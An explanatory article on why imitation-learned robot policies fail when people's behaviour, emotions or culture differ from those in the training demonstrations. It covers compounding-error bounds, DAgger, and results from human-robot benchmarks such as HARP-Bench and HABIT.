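# How robots fail when people's behaviour, emotions or culture differ from their training

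## How robots learn from demonstrations, and what changes when the people change

Robots increasingly work near people in homes, care homes, hospitals, shops and schools. To act sensibly there, a robot needs some assumption about what the people around it will do, which roboticists call a human model. Engineers sometimes write this assumption as a rule, such as that a pedestrian will step aside for the robot, but often it is only implicit in the recordings from which the robot learns. Either way, it comes from particular people in a particular mood, and it can be wrong about a frightened visitor, a child who wants to play or a person who grew up with other customs. How the robot fails when the assumption is wrong depends largely on how it learned.

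### Policies and demonstrations

A robot's policy is the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. Nowadays it is usually a neural network. Several times a second, the policy takes in an observation, such as a camera image and the angles of the robot's joints, and outputs an action, such as a small movement of the hand. It is nearly impossible to write a policy by hand for a task like folding a shirt, because a shirt can lie on a table in too many ways. Engineers therefore collect demonstrations, which are recordings of a task done correctly, often by a person steering the robot. In the recordings behind *Learning to Evaluate Autonomous Behaviour in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), an operator wearing a sensor suit and a virtual-reality headset saw through a humanoid robot's cameras and steered it by moving, while another person interacted with the robot. The recordings covered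 seven kinds of encounter, including a wave of the hand, and totalled 160 minutes.

Imitation learning means training a policy to copy the actions in demonstrations. In its plainest form, behavioural cloning, each recorded moment becomes an exercise with a known answer: the camera showed this, and the demonstrator did that. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write the procedure as

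$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{(o_t, a_t)} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action, and $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the policy gives to an action after an observation. Training searches for the policy under which the demonstrator's actions come out as most probable. Nothing in the formula refers to the purpose of the task or to the people present. They influence the policy only as far as they show up in the recordings.

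A vision-language-action model is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes each demonstration in the training data as a set of images, a sequence of actions and a sentence that states the goal. Google introduced the name in July 2023 for its model RT-2, and Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* explains how that model worked. Engineers started with a model already trained on text and images from the web. They gave it a picture from the robot's camera and asked what action the robot should take to, say, move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift. The model returned a row of numbers that set the gripper's position, its angle and how far to open its fingers. The robot moved a few inches, took a new picture and repeated the cycle dozens of times for a single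 task. To train the model to produce these numbers, Google's workers steered 13 robots through more than 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months.

Taylor Swift appeared in none of those demonstrations. The model learned what she looks like from the web and how to move a can from the workers. What it knows about people in the room is probably split in the same way. A model of this type may have learned a lot about fear, play and politeness from the web, but if nobody in its demonstrations was afraid, it has had no example of how to move when someone is afraid.

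RT-2's fastest version managed about five actions a second, and the robot moved jerkily. Later models are far more capable. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for Physical Intelligence that was trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then improved through practice. It made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. In November 2026 Google DeepMind introduced a model that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as the company's most capable of this class. Google credits it with a 43% rise in safely completed tasks near people, according to kv.by's Russian-language news report *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Google measured this itself and gave one figure for everybody nearby, so readers can't tell whether the model works as safely around alarmed people as around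 calm ones.

Part of the gain in smoothness came from action chunking. A chunked policy plans a sequence of actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before it uses a new observation. Lazzati and colleagues observe that nearly every large robot policy since 2023 works this way, and it performs better than choosing one action at a time. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence's models use chunks of up to 50 actions and ideally run at about 50 actions a second, so a full chunk would last about a second. Unlike a cup, a startled person can move within that second, and a robot carrying out the full chunk would not respond until it finished.

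### Why small errors compound

A policy never copies its demonstrations perfectly, and small errors can compound. Suppose a robot arm has learned to carry a cup to a shelf but drifts two centimetres to the left of every path in its demonstrations. The camera image now differs slightly from every image in the training data, so the next action is a little less reliable. The arm then drifts further, and the images differ even more. Because the demonstrator never drifted, the demonstrations don't show how to correct the error.

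Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced the problem to an assumption borrowed from ordinary machine learning, that the examples a system meets in use come from the same source as those in its training. This can hold for a program that labels photographs, because its label for one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. But a robot's actions affect what it sees next, so its own policy causes a difference between the situations in training and those in use. Such a difference, whatever its cause, is called distribution shift, and a situation is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the training data in a way that matters to the task.

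The damage has a ceiling, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, a paper for a 2011 conference, restate from the earlier work. Let $T$ be the number of steps in the task. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator's, averaged over the situations that the demonstrator met. Each step costs something between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible), and $J$ is the expected total. Then

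$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator. The square arises because length counts twice: a longer task offers more occasions for a first mistake, and each mistake can spoil more of the steps that remain. Take $T = 50$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, one wrong action in a thousand. The chance of going wrong somewhere in 50 steps is about 50 × 0.001 = 0.05. In the worst case the mistake comes at the very start and the robot has no way back, so it loses all 50 steps, and the expected loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Double the length of the task and the ceiling rises to 10. Most tasks are kinder than this, but the bound is tight in the mathematical sense: tasks exist in which the extra cost really does grow with the square of the length.

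Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. A person first demonstrates the task, and the engineers train a policy on the recordings. The robot then runs that policy, mistakes included, while the expert supplies, for each situation the robot reaches, the action that he or she would have taken there. These answers join the old recordings, the engineers train a new policy on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. After some rounds the data include the drifting cup together with the correct way back. The ceiling becomes

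$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

which grows roughly in proportion to $T$. With the same numbers, $T\epsilon$ is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 before the constant $u$, against 2.5 for plain copying.

The size of that advantage depends on $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If $u$ is 5, the ceiling is 0.25. If a single mistake ruins everything, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the ceiling 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 again and removes DAgger's advantage. The error rate $\epsilon_N$ may well be higher than $\epsilon$, because it is that of the best single policy over all the collected situations, including the awkward ones. The last term, $O(1)$, is a fixed amount that does not grow with the task. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at Super Mario Bros., but neither game involves bystanders.

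Both ceilings assume that an action is either right or wrong, which fits pressing buttons better than moving an arm. Arm movements vary continuously, and no learned movement matches the demonstrator's exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the error of a simple, smooth policy can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps small disturbances by itself. They also found that demonstrations that spread widely enough around the ideal path keep the error limited, and that chunked policies did much better than single-step ones in simulation.

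Current practice uses a looser form of DAgger's idea. Amin and colleagues let an expert take over by remote control when the robot went wrong, and trained their model on these interventions alongside the robot's own attempts. This roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. *OopsieRecover* (2026) uses only five to eight corrections per task. A person corrects the robot and describes the intended behaviour in words, and a second model proposes explanations that might apply to other situations. Progress on real-world tasks rose from 35.1% to 61.0%. That is a large gain from little data, but it covers only three tasks, and the method was motivated by failures such as collisions, dropped objects and a lid that would not close.

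### Putting the person into the equation

A small change can push a policy out of its training distribution. In *DexRoam* (2026), a mobile two-handed robot had to pick up a can of chips. When the experimenters changed the background scene, success fell from 50% to 20% for a policy trained only on robot data, and from 90% to 55% for one also trained on recordings of people doing such tasks themselves. With very large datasets, even the developers lose track of what counts as new. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company acknowledges this problem with its model π0.7.

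Some shifts do not change the camera image. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a task that a robot could do either by sliding or by picking and placing. The demonstrations showed sliding twice as often, and the policy always slid. The experimenters then changed the distribution of weight in a bin, which the robot could not perceive. This made sliding unreliable, and the policy failed every time. After they filtered the demonstrations to favour the more reliable strategy, the success rate rose to between 84% and 88%.

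A person's state of mind is hidden in much the same way as the weight in the bin, and it too decides which strategy works. Write $s_t$ for the situation at time $t$, $a^R_t$ for the robot's action and $a^H_t$ for the person's. The next situation depends on both:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a^R_t, a^H_t), \qquad a^H_t \sim \pi_H(a \mid s_t, e, c)$$

$P$ describes the physics of the room, how cups fall and doors swing. $\pi_H$ is the person's own policy: the probabilities of what he or she might do in situation $s$, given an emotional state $e$ and a culture $c$. Since the robot does not choose the human action, the world it has to deal with is an average over the things the person might do:

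$$P_{e,c}(s' \mid s, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, e, c)\, P(s' \mid s, a^R, a^H)$$

A change in $e$ or $c$ that alters what the person does therefore changes the robot's environment, even if no object in the room moves.

In an invented example, a robot holds out a mug to a relaxed person, who takes it 95 times in 100 and otherwise pulls their hand back. A person whom the robot has just startled takes it only 40 times in 100. The robot is then left holding the mug with no hand beneath it in 60 cases in 100 instead of 5, and training data from relaxed partners contains few or no examples of that situation.

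DAgger does not remove this difficulty. It gathers corrections in the situations the robot reaches with the people who happen to be there, and its guarantee holds for their $P_{e,c}$. The constant $u$ also depends on the person, so the same error rate can do much more harm with one partner than with another. If a patient partner reaches again after a clumsy handover, the robot loses a few steps, but if a frightened partner leaves the room, it loses the rest of the task.

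Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Adapt*, call this human–robot interaction distribution shift and distinguish it from the shift that a policy causes by its own actions. They measured its effect in a simulated space of 12 by 12 metres with 20 pedestrians. One navigation policy had learned, by trial and error rather than from demonstrations, among pedestrians who took account of the robot. It reached its goal in 99.20% of runs when all the pedestrians took account of it, 82.40% when half did and 59.52% when none did. In that last case, all the remaining runs ended in a collision. A policy that had learned among pedestrians who ignored the robot was safe in both unmixed crowds, with success rates of 97.20% and 100%, but where people made way, its paths were about 50% longer than necessary (16.19 metres against 10.66).

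The simulated pedestrians followed a fixed collision-avoidance rule and either took the robot into account or ignored it. Real people hesitate, change their minds and look at their phones. The experiment therefore isolates the mechanism well, but it doesn't measure how often a policy would encounter it on a real pavement.

A robot cannot measure $e$ or $c$ directly. Santjoko and colleagues treat a pedestrian's response to the robot as hidden, so the robot can only estimate its probability from how the person moves. Emotion should also be treated as hidden. A camera can record a raised eyebrow, a microphone can record a higher voice, and a wristband can record a faster pulse, but emotion recognition has to infer the person's state from these signs and the context. That inference can be wrong, since climbing stairs also raises the pulse.

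Culture varies within a country, so nationality is a poor proxy for it. How close people stand to a stranger and how directly they refuse an offer can differ between generations, between a city and a village, or between two workplaces on the same street. The same person may follow different customs at work and at home. If designers set $c$ to a nationality, they give the robot an average over people whose customs differ.

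### Three kinds of change

The simplest kind of change is new behaviour, when people do something that the training data hardly contain. For example, a child runs up to a delivery robot and hugs it. In the equation, $\pi_H$ now gives non-negligible probability to an action that was almost absent before, and the robot encounters situations for which it has no example. *HABIT* (2026) shows how specific the gap in the data can be. It used human-present data, meaning demonstrations recorded while a person shares the robot's workspace. Changes in clothing and body shape reduced performance modestly. With two people nearby, the policy avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same time, which recordings with one person could not include.

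Testing a robot with new people is therefore a weak test of how it handles new behaviour. *Learning to Evaluate Autonomous Behaviour in Human-Robot Interaction* included people who were absent from the training data and classed them as a mild shift in appearance and interaction style. That is reasonable if the new people behave much like those in the training data. Because new behaviour looks unusual, a monitor can in principle detect it while the robot is running and trigger a fallback, such as slowing, retreating or asking for help.

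A familiar signal with a different meaning gives no such warning. One person raises an open hand to greet the robot, and another to make it stop. The camera images look the same and are well within the training data. Only the likelihood of each intention, given the gesture, has changed. If most people who raised a hand in the training data were greeting the robot, it will keep moving, with high confidence, towards someone who wants it to stop. More recordings of raised hands from the same population would make this worse. The robot needs other evidence, perhaps that the person has stepped back or sounds tense, or it needs to ask what they mean.

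People may also disagree about what the robot should do. One host is glad when a robot clears each plate as soon as it is empty, but another finds it rude to clear anything while a guest is still eating. Both may sit, eat and gesture in the same way, so the robot can perceive and predict everything correctly and still give offence. In the bounds, the change of host changes the cost of each action. Both bounds start from the demonstrator's own cost, $J(\pi^*)$, which is high if the demonstrator's habits offend the new host. A robot that copies the demonstrator perfectly, with $\epsilon = 0$, has the same high cost.

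Some robots infer a goal from demonstrations and then pursue it, but they can still fail when the people change. *GIFT* (2026) explains that demonstrations cover only some situations, so a robot can infer a goal that fits every demonstration but is not what the person wanted. For example, a robot that has served one household may have inferred "remove empty plates" when the host meant "make the guests comfortable". *GIFT* aims to tie the learned goal to the person's higher-level intent, so that it carries over to new objects, layouts and contexts. That should help when two hosts want the same thing but differ in how to achieve it, though if they want different things, the robot still has to find out from them what each one wants.

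Fear, for example, can cause all of these changes at once. A frightened person moves differently, may smile from embarrassment rather than pleasure, and wants the robot to keep further away. A failure rate alone will not show which change caused the failures, and a repair aimed at the wrong one may achieve little. Footage of frightened people would teach a robot how they move but not how far away they want it to stay.

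### How an average hides a weak group

Suppose a robot succeeds 95% of the time with group A and 50% of the time with group B. If B makes up a share $q$ of the people, the overall rate is

$$S = (1 - q) \times 0.95 + q \times 0.50$$

In a test where B is 5% of the participants, $S$ is 0.9025 + 0.025, or about 93%, so the robot looks ready for use. In a place where B is 60% of the users, $S$ is 0.38 + 0.30, or 68%. The drop comes only from the different mix of people, since the robot and each group's behaviour are the same.

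A larger test of the same kind would not help much. If group B makes up 5% of 200 trials, only ten trials involve group B. If five of those succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19% to 81%.

The average also affects what developers choose to work on. Raising the success rate with A from 95% to 98% adds 2.85 points to the test score, while raising the rate with B from 50% to 90% adds only 2. A team that wants a higher test score will therefore prefer to improve the rate with A, although this would raise the success rate among actual users by only 1.2 points, and improving the rate with B would raise it by 24.

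Because $\epsilon$ is also an average, it can hide a higher error rate for one group, which compounding then makes worse. If the earlier rate of one wrong action in a thousand comes entirely from a group that supplies a twentieth of the data, that group's rate is one in fifty, or 0.02. Over 50 steps, the ceiling on errors for plain copying is then 2,500 × 0.02 = 50, which allows an error at every step, while the reported training error is still 0.001.

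Reporting success rates separately for each group helps only if people are grouped by the difference that causes the failures. For example, a table by nationality could show the same success rate in two countries and hide the fact that, in both, the robot fails with people who are afraid of it.

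## Robot arms trained without people nearby, then with them

Most large collections of robot demonstrations show an arm working alone, steered by an operator, with nobody else touching anything on the table. Training a policy on these recordings unintentionally builds in the assumption that no people are nearby. *HABIT* points out that more recordings of the same kind cannot correct this, because an operator cannot demonstrate how to hand over a tool when nobody is there to take it. Two projects from 2026 measured how well arms work when a person is present, and how much it helps to train them on data that includes people. One used an animated person in a simulator, and the other recorded real people working across a table from a pair of real arms.

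### A simulated person at the table

*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) has 37 tasks in which a robot arm shares a table with an animated human figure, or avatar. In seven tasks the avatar gives a cue. For example, when it drinks from a cup, the robot should pour water, and when it carries a plate towards a microwave, the robot should open the door. In ten tasks the avatar helps, for example by stacking one of three bowls and leaving the rest to the robot. In another ten it interrupts. Just as the gripper nears an object, the avatar picks something up to look at it, and the robot has to wait and then carry on from wherever the object ends up. In the remaining ten the avatar does unrelated work nearby. An episode counts as a success only if the robot finishes the task without touching the avatar.

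Zhou and colleagues wrote two conventional programs, called experts, to check that the tasks were possible. Both receive the exact position of every object and use the same hand-written steps, grasps and motion planner. One also receives the avatar's pose, when each of the avatar's actions starts and ends, and what the robot should be doing in response. The team then trained four policies by imitation on 300 demonstrations of each task. The table shows both experts and two of the policies, ACT and π0. ACT is an imitation-learning method from 2023 that uses action chunks, and π0 is a vision-language-action model that Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024.

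| What the avatar does | Expert informed about the avatar | Uninformed expert | ACT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a cue (7 tasks) | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Helps (10) | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Interrupts (10) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Works nearby (10) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| All 37 tasks | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The uninformed expert's average of 0.48 combines very different results. When the avatar was busy with something else, the program could ignore it and still finish nearly every time without a collision. When the avatar interrupted, the program scored 0.00 on average and no higher than 0.02 on any single task. Its grasps and plans were as good as the informed expert's, but it kept to its plan even when the avatar was holding the object. Results on the cueing tasks varied. The uninformed expert opened the microwave every time, since the right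 action there is the same whatever the avatar does. In another cueing task, the avatar finishes chopping vegetables and holds out the kitchen knife for the robot to take. The uninformed expert and all four trained policies failed at this in every episode.

π0 did best of the four, with 0.19. Its training had covered all 37 tasks with the avatar present, so this is not the score of a policy that has never met a person. Nor was π0 simply bad at moving objects. It stacked the bowls in 93% of episodes when the avatar worked on something else, in 32% when the avatar picked up a bowl to inspect it, and in 2% when the avatar stacked one of the bowls itself. Help was more disruptive than interference here, apparently because the robot has to notice that part of its job is already done. Physical Intelligence has released several stronger models since π0, so 0.19 probably understates what its current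 ones could do.

The policies did learn something about waiting from the recordings, though very unevenly across tasks. When the avatar interrupted a task that involved putting food in a skillet, ACT succeeded in 51% of episodes and the uninformed expert in none. On six of the other nine interrupted tasks, ACT succeeded in 2% of episodes or fewer.

### Success and collisions

π0 touched the avatar in 20.7% of episodes, slightly more often than it succeeded. ACT succeeded about half as often as π0 but also collided about half as often, in 10.2% of episodes, and its closest approach to the avatar averaged 13.3 centimetres against 9.5. One likely reason is that an arm that gets on with the job spends more time where the avatar's hands are, while an arm that stalls halfway touches nobody. The uninformed expert fits this explanation, since it was much better at the tasks than any trained policy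 and collided in 29.9% of episodes. But clumsiness is no protection either. SmolVLA, a smaller vision-language-action model, had both the lowest success rate of the four policies (6%) and the highest collision rate (21.4%).

Imitation learning does little to make a robot arm more careful near people, because training penalises a two-centimetre error equally whether the space beside the movement is empty or contains a hand. Policies can also succeed at a task while acting unsafely when no people are present. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), fifteen policies that completed more than 90% of their simulated tabletop tasks still did something unsafe, such as pressing too hard or disturbing an unrelated object, in 18% to 28% of episodes.

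Zhou and colleagues attributed 60% to 66% of the policies' failures around the avatar to botched handling or failure to recover after the avatar changed something, and 22% to 27% to collisions. The collision range is hard to reconcile with the figures for ACT, in which collisions are about 11% of its failures. The breakdown is therefore best treated as rough, but it still matters for choosing a fix.

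Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, add a filter between the trained policy and the arm without changing the policy. The filter uses the robot's perception to locate obstacles and adjusts any movement that would bring the arm, or an object it is holding, too close to one. In a simulated test with obstacles, the filter raised the collision avoidance rate from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot also completed more tasks. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter on a real arm, with moving obstacles and people interfering.

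Such a filter has the advantage of needing no data recorded with people present. But by a rough calculation, even a perfect filter that turned all of π0's collisions into successes would raise π0's success rate only from 19% to about 40%. The filter can keep the arm away from a person's hand, but it cannot detect that the person has already stacked the bowl.

### The same tasks with and without a person

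All four policies had trained with the avatar present, so their scores do not show how much of the difficulty came from the avatar. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained two sets of ACT policies on 25 of the tasks, one on demonstrations without the avatar and the other on matched demonstrations with it. Each set used 300 demonstrations per task.

The policies trained alone succeeded in 42% of episodes when tested alone and in 10% with the avatar present. Matched training, which used 300 demonstrations per task with a person present, raised the 10% to 15%, recovering 5 of the 32 percentage points lost. Performance without the avatar was practically unchanged, at 41%. The gain was largest when the avatar helped (from 10% to 18%) and smallest when it interrupted (from 5% to 8%). With 100 test episodes per task, the improvement is probably not due to chance differences between episodes, but the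 test does not show how much the results would vary if the same policies were retrained from scratch.

The most puzzling loss, from 42% to 14% success, came when the avatar was only working nearby. The goal had not changed, and the uninformed expert's 0.97 shows that the avatar's body was seldom in the way. The unfamiliar moving figure in the camera images explains at most part of the loss. It may have caused the policy to make small errors that then compounded, but matched training included the figure in the images and raised success only to 19%. A figure that moves differently in every episode may make the task harder to learn from 300 examples.

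*Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) offers some contrary evidence. In an informal check without reported figures, its experimenters ran vision-language-action models on a conventional arm and a soft one while people moved freely in view. They saw no effect as long as nobody covered or interrupted the workspace. This is consistent with the fact that π0, which was pretrained on a great deal of robot data, handled an avatar working nearby better than ACT did. Someone walking past in the background is also a much milder test than someone reaching across the same table.

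Zhou and colleagues then tested ACT, still trained only on simulator data, on a real arm that had to put objects into a bin. Each setting had 30 trials. A policy trained without people succeeded 12 times (0.40) when it worked alone, 4 times (0.13) when a person helped by dealing with one of the objects, and never when a person interrupted by picking up or inspecting an object the robot needed. After matched training, successes with a helper rose to 10 (0.33), but the robot still never succeeded when interrupted.

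With only 30 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the rise from 4 to 10 successes runs from about −1 to +41 percentage points, so the improvement is promising but not certain. The result of zero successes is more informative, because a policy with a true success rate of 10% would fail 30 times in a row in only about 4% of such tests. A robot with a helper has less to do and must notice this, whereas an interrupted robot has to abandon a movement, keep clear, judge when the person has finished and start again with the object in a new place. Each of those steps depends on the timing of a real person, which the scripted avatar reproduces only loosely.

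### Why operators had to retreat

*HABIT* addresses the problem by recording robots with people present. It contains 10,563 episodes, totalling 164 hours, from two real arms across 60 tasks. In a third of the tasks, the person and the robot do one job together, as when the robot lifts a cup and a bowl off a tray so that the person can lay a napkin underneath. In another third, they work in parallel in the same space. For example, the robot sorts the cans out of a pile of rubbish while the person sorts the bottles. In the rest, the person gives directions, usually by pointing.

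The researchers trained two vision-language-action models, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.6 from Nvidia, on about 200 of these recordings for each of six test tasks. For comparison, they trained the same models on recordings of the same operator doing the robot's part with nobody across the table. They could do this for only four of the tasks, because the other two require a partner. Training on the recordings with a person present gave better results overall, especially in parallel work. It made little difference in a task where the robot had to serve a particular donut, because the written instruction already identified the donut by its position, so the person's pointing added nothing.

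In an early version of the rubbish-sorting task, including a person in the training recordings was not enough to teach a policy to avoid collisions. The operators stopped the arm where it was whenever the person reached in, and a policy trained on these recordings frequently collided with the person. The researchers then told the operators to pull the arm back decisively whenever a collision threatened, and policies trained on the new recordings learned to get out of the way.

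Pausing was safe when the operators did it, but it is harder for a policy to copy safely than retreating. A paused arm stays in the path of the person's hand, so a policy that stops a moment late or a few centimetres too far makes contact, while a retreat leaves a margin for such errors. Pausing may also be harder to learn because π0.5 received the current camera images and the position of the arm, but no record of how fast the arm had been moving. An arm that has paused halfway to a can looks much like an arm on its way to one, and in most of the recordings the next action from that position is to keep going. A retreat is a distinct movement that the policy can learn to link to the sight of an approaching hand.

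After the change, π0.5 retreated in all 92 conflicts in the two parallel-work tasks. A conflict means that the person's arm entered the robot's workspace while the robot was acting. GR00T N1.6 retreated in 89% of 47 conflicts in one task and 95% of 63 in the other. Even with π0.5's perfect record over 92 conflicts, its true collision rate could still be about 3%. The tasks were set up to produce two or three conflicts per trial, so a 3% rate would mean a collision in roughly one trial in twelve. All 92 conflicts also involved the same person, who followed a fixed plan for what to pick up and in which order.

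### Acting before the cue

In the pointing tasks, the trained policy failed in another way, by starting to move on the instruction alone, before the person pointed. In the early recordings, the person had always pointed as soon as the robot had its instruction. The researchers then randomly varied the delay before the gesture, up to 30 seconds in a task where the robot put bread into one of four containers and up to 20 seconds in the donut task. The new policy no longer started early and waited steadily for gestures that came up to four minutes late.

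A related rule in *HABIT*, applied to every task, allowed the person and the operator each to act only after seeing what the other did, and banned any signal that the cameras would miss. Both knew the order of the steps by heart, so the operator was tempted to start moving before the person had given any sign. A policy cannot learn when to act from a recording of that, because the operator is moving from memory and not in response to anything the cameras recorded.

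Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Assist*, independently found premature action in robots that hand tools and parts to someone assembling a small chair or a radio. The robots sometimes offered an object before the person held out a hand. Xu and colleagues traced this to the way their policies predict actions in chunks of 16. The training recordings contain ten actions a second, so each chunk covers 1.6 seconds. Suppose that in one recording the person holds out a hand at ten seconds and the operator responds at once. The image at nine seconds shows the person still busy, but its chunk runs to 10.6 seconds and ends with 0.6 seconds of movement towards the person. From this example, the policy learns to sometimes set off while the person is still busy. Xu and colleagues call this action leakage.

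Such misleading examples are more common when the wait is short. If the person always holds out a hand after two seconds, 80% of the waiting images are paired with a chunk that contains movement. If the wait lasts 30 seconds, the share is about 5%. Long and varied waits therefore reduce the problem without removing it. Xu and colleagues likewise hold that extra recordings of waiting reduce false starts but do not eliminate them.

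It also helps to carry out less of each chunk before looking again. The policies in *HABIT* predicted 10 or 16 actions but carried out only four, which took about 0.4 seconds, so the arm never made the movements predicted later in the chunk. This, rather than the random delays, may explain some of their ability to wait. Either way, a four-minute wait is a good result, since it means about 600 chunks in a row without a false start.

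Short steps make a robot slower and jerkier, so Xu and colleagues looked for a way to keep longer ones. Their method finds the positions where the arm tended to wait in the demonstrations. When the arm is near one of these, the robot generates several candidate chunks of actions, prefers those that end close to the waiting position and pulls the arm gently back towards it. In one comparison, the robot held a tool for five minutes beside a motionless partner and carried out 12 actions at a time. It made an average of seven premature handovers without the method and none with it, which is a large difference, though there were only two runs of each.

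Sixteen participants then built the radio with two versions of the robot, one that carried out four actions at a time and one that carried out 12 and used the steering method. Eleven preferred the 12-action version, which was faster and had fewer breakdowns that needed a reset. But it also bumped participants' hands more often, about eight times in total against one (an average of 0.5 times per session against 0.06). The extra bumps probably came from the longer sequences of actions rather than the steering, since seven of the eight happened where the steering was inactive. At the speed used in the study, 12 actions take about 0.8 seconds, and a hand can move a long way in that time. Nobody complained about the bumps in the interviews, but the participants had all volunteered to work with a robot arm.

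In the tests of waiting, the partner sat still with both hands on the table. Xu and colleagues noticed that the robot made false starts more often when the partner moved about, but did not report how much more often or which movements triggered them. If the effect is general, a nervous person who fidgets would receive more unwanted offers than a calm one, and each offer might well make them more nervous.

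When nobody was in the room, the bread policy trained only on human-present data kept waiting for a gesture. The researchers then trained a policy on recordings made both with and without a person. It had the highest success rate in both tasks, whether or not a person was present. Human-present data therefore seems to work best when added to ordinary demonstrations.

### New clothes and new bodies

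In the main tests in *HABIT*, the policies worked with one operator, who wore the clothes that appeared most often in the training data for each task. π0.5 succeeded in 75.8% of these trials, averaged over the six tasks. When the same person wore colours missing from the training data, success fell to 65.0%. With two people who had not appeared in that data, it fell to 64.2%. The researchers chose the people in this test for their different builds, with weights of 57, 77 and 120 kilograms.

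The sample sizes need some care here. Each task had 20 trials per condition, and in rubbish sorting 13 of the 20 succeeded. With an observed rate $\hat{p} = 0.65$, $n = 20$ trials and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, Wilson's formula for the interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

which gives a range from about 43% to 82%. A single task can therefore say very little about the effect of a new shirt. All six tasks together provide 120 trials per condition, and the standard error of the drop in the clothing test is

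$$\sqrt{\frac{0.758 \times 0.242}{120} + \frac{0.650 \times 0.350}{120}} \approx 0.059$$

The drop of 10.8 points therefore has a 95% interval from about −1 to 22 points. For new bodies, the drop is 11.7 points, with an interval from just above 0 to about 23. Both results are at the edge of what chance could produce, and are compatible with anything from almost no effect to extra failures in more than a fifth of all trials. Detecting a true fall from 75% to 65% four times out of five would have taken about 325 trials in each condition.

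The interval for unfamiliar people is also too narrow because it is calculated as if the 120 trials were independent, although only two unfamiliar people took part in each task. If both moved much like the familiar operator, more trials with them would not show how well the robot works with someone who moves differently.

Most of the additional failures were ordinary handling errors, such as a missed grasp. The robot still retreated from the person and kept in step with them fairly well, but it chose the wrong target more often when someone with a different build pointed. This makes sense, because a longer arm or a different shoulder height changes the angle from which the robot has to work out where the finger is aimed.

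The person's own view might help with this. The researchers recorded it with a camera on the person's head but did not use it for training. In *EDITH* (2026), the person wears smart glasses that send the robot a first-person picture and the direction of their gaze. The robot combines these with what the person says, so it can follow even a brief gesture. This could suit a colleague at a workbench, but a frightened visitor or a child who runs up to the robot will not be wearing the glasses.

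Both collisions in *HABIT*'s two-person test, described in the previous section, involved the rubbish-sorting policy. Its success rate was still 65%, the same as with one person, which again shows that success rate is a poor measure of safety. The two people mostly took turns and only sometimes moved at the same time, so two collisions are too few to estimate a collision rate for simultaneous movement.

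### Who was in the recordings

The avatars in *HARP-Bench* have 46 different appearances, and many of their movements come from recordings of professional actors, but their behaviour is scripted. An interruption begins when the gripper reaches a certain place, and the avatar then plays its movement through. It does not hesitate because the arm came too close last time, or snatch a bowl away in annoyance. Zhou and colleagues say their tests leave out, among other things, how person and robot continuously adapt to each other and whether people would find the robot's behaviour comfortable.

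*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the simulated human in another way, using 462 combinations of a hand and the object it holds. At the hardest level, the robot has to avoid hands in unfamiliar postures that hold unfamiliar objects. This is a demanding test of how well the robot handles shapes and positions, but a hand alone shows little about how the person feels.

The people in *HABIT* are real and react to the robot, which makes its evidence stronger for ordinary cooperation. But they were about ten operators in one room, all full-time employees trained by the institution for the job, with safety briefings and an emergency stop within reach. The researchers deliberately varied the operators' speed and clothes. Neither they nor Zhou and colleagues tried to make anyone frightened, angry or playful, or compared people with different customs. Both projects therefore changed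 what people do but left the emotional state $e$ and the culture $c$ out of the design.

A privacy check in *HABIT* shows that the six tasks depended little on emotion. The researchers blurred every face in the training data and trained π0.5 again. The success rate changed by at most one trial in 20 on any task, and collisions, premature steps and pointing errors were as frequent as before. The policies therefore did not need facial expressions and could rely on arm movements, posture and the layout of the table. Expressions may still be useful to a robot in other settings, since the operators in these tasks had no reason to communicate with their faces.

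The public version of the dataset has no sound, and all faces are blurred. This protects the operators, but it also prevents anyone from using the recordings to teach a robot to respond to a worried look or a raised voice. They still show posture and movement, so a policy could in principle learn from how a startled person flinches, if later recordings include startled people.

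## Assistive and cooperative robots tested on simulated partners

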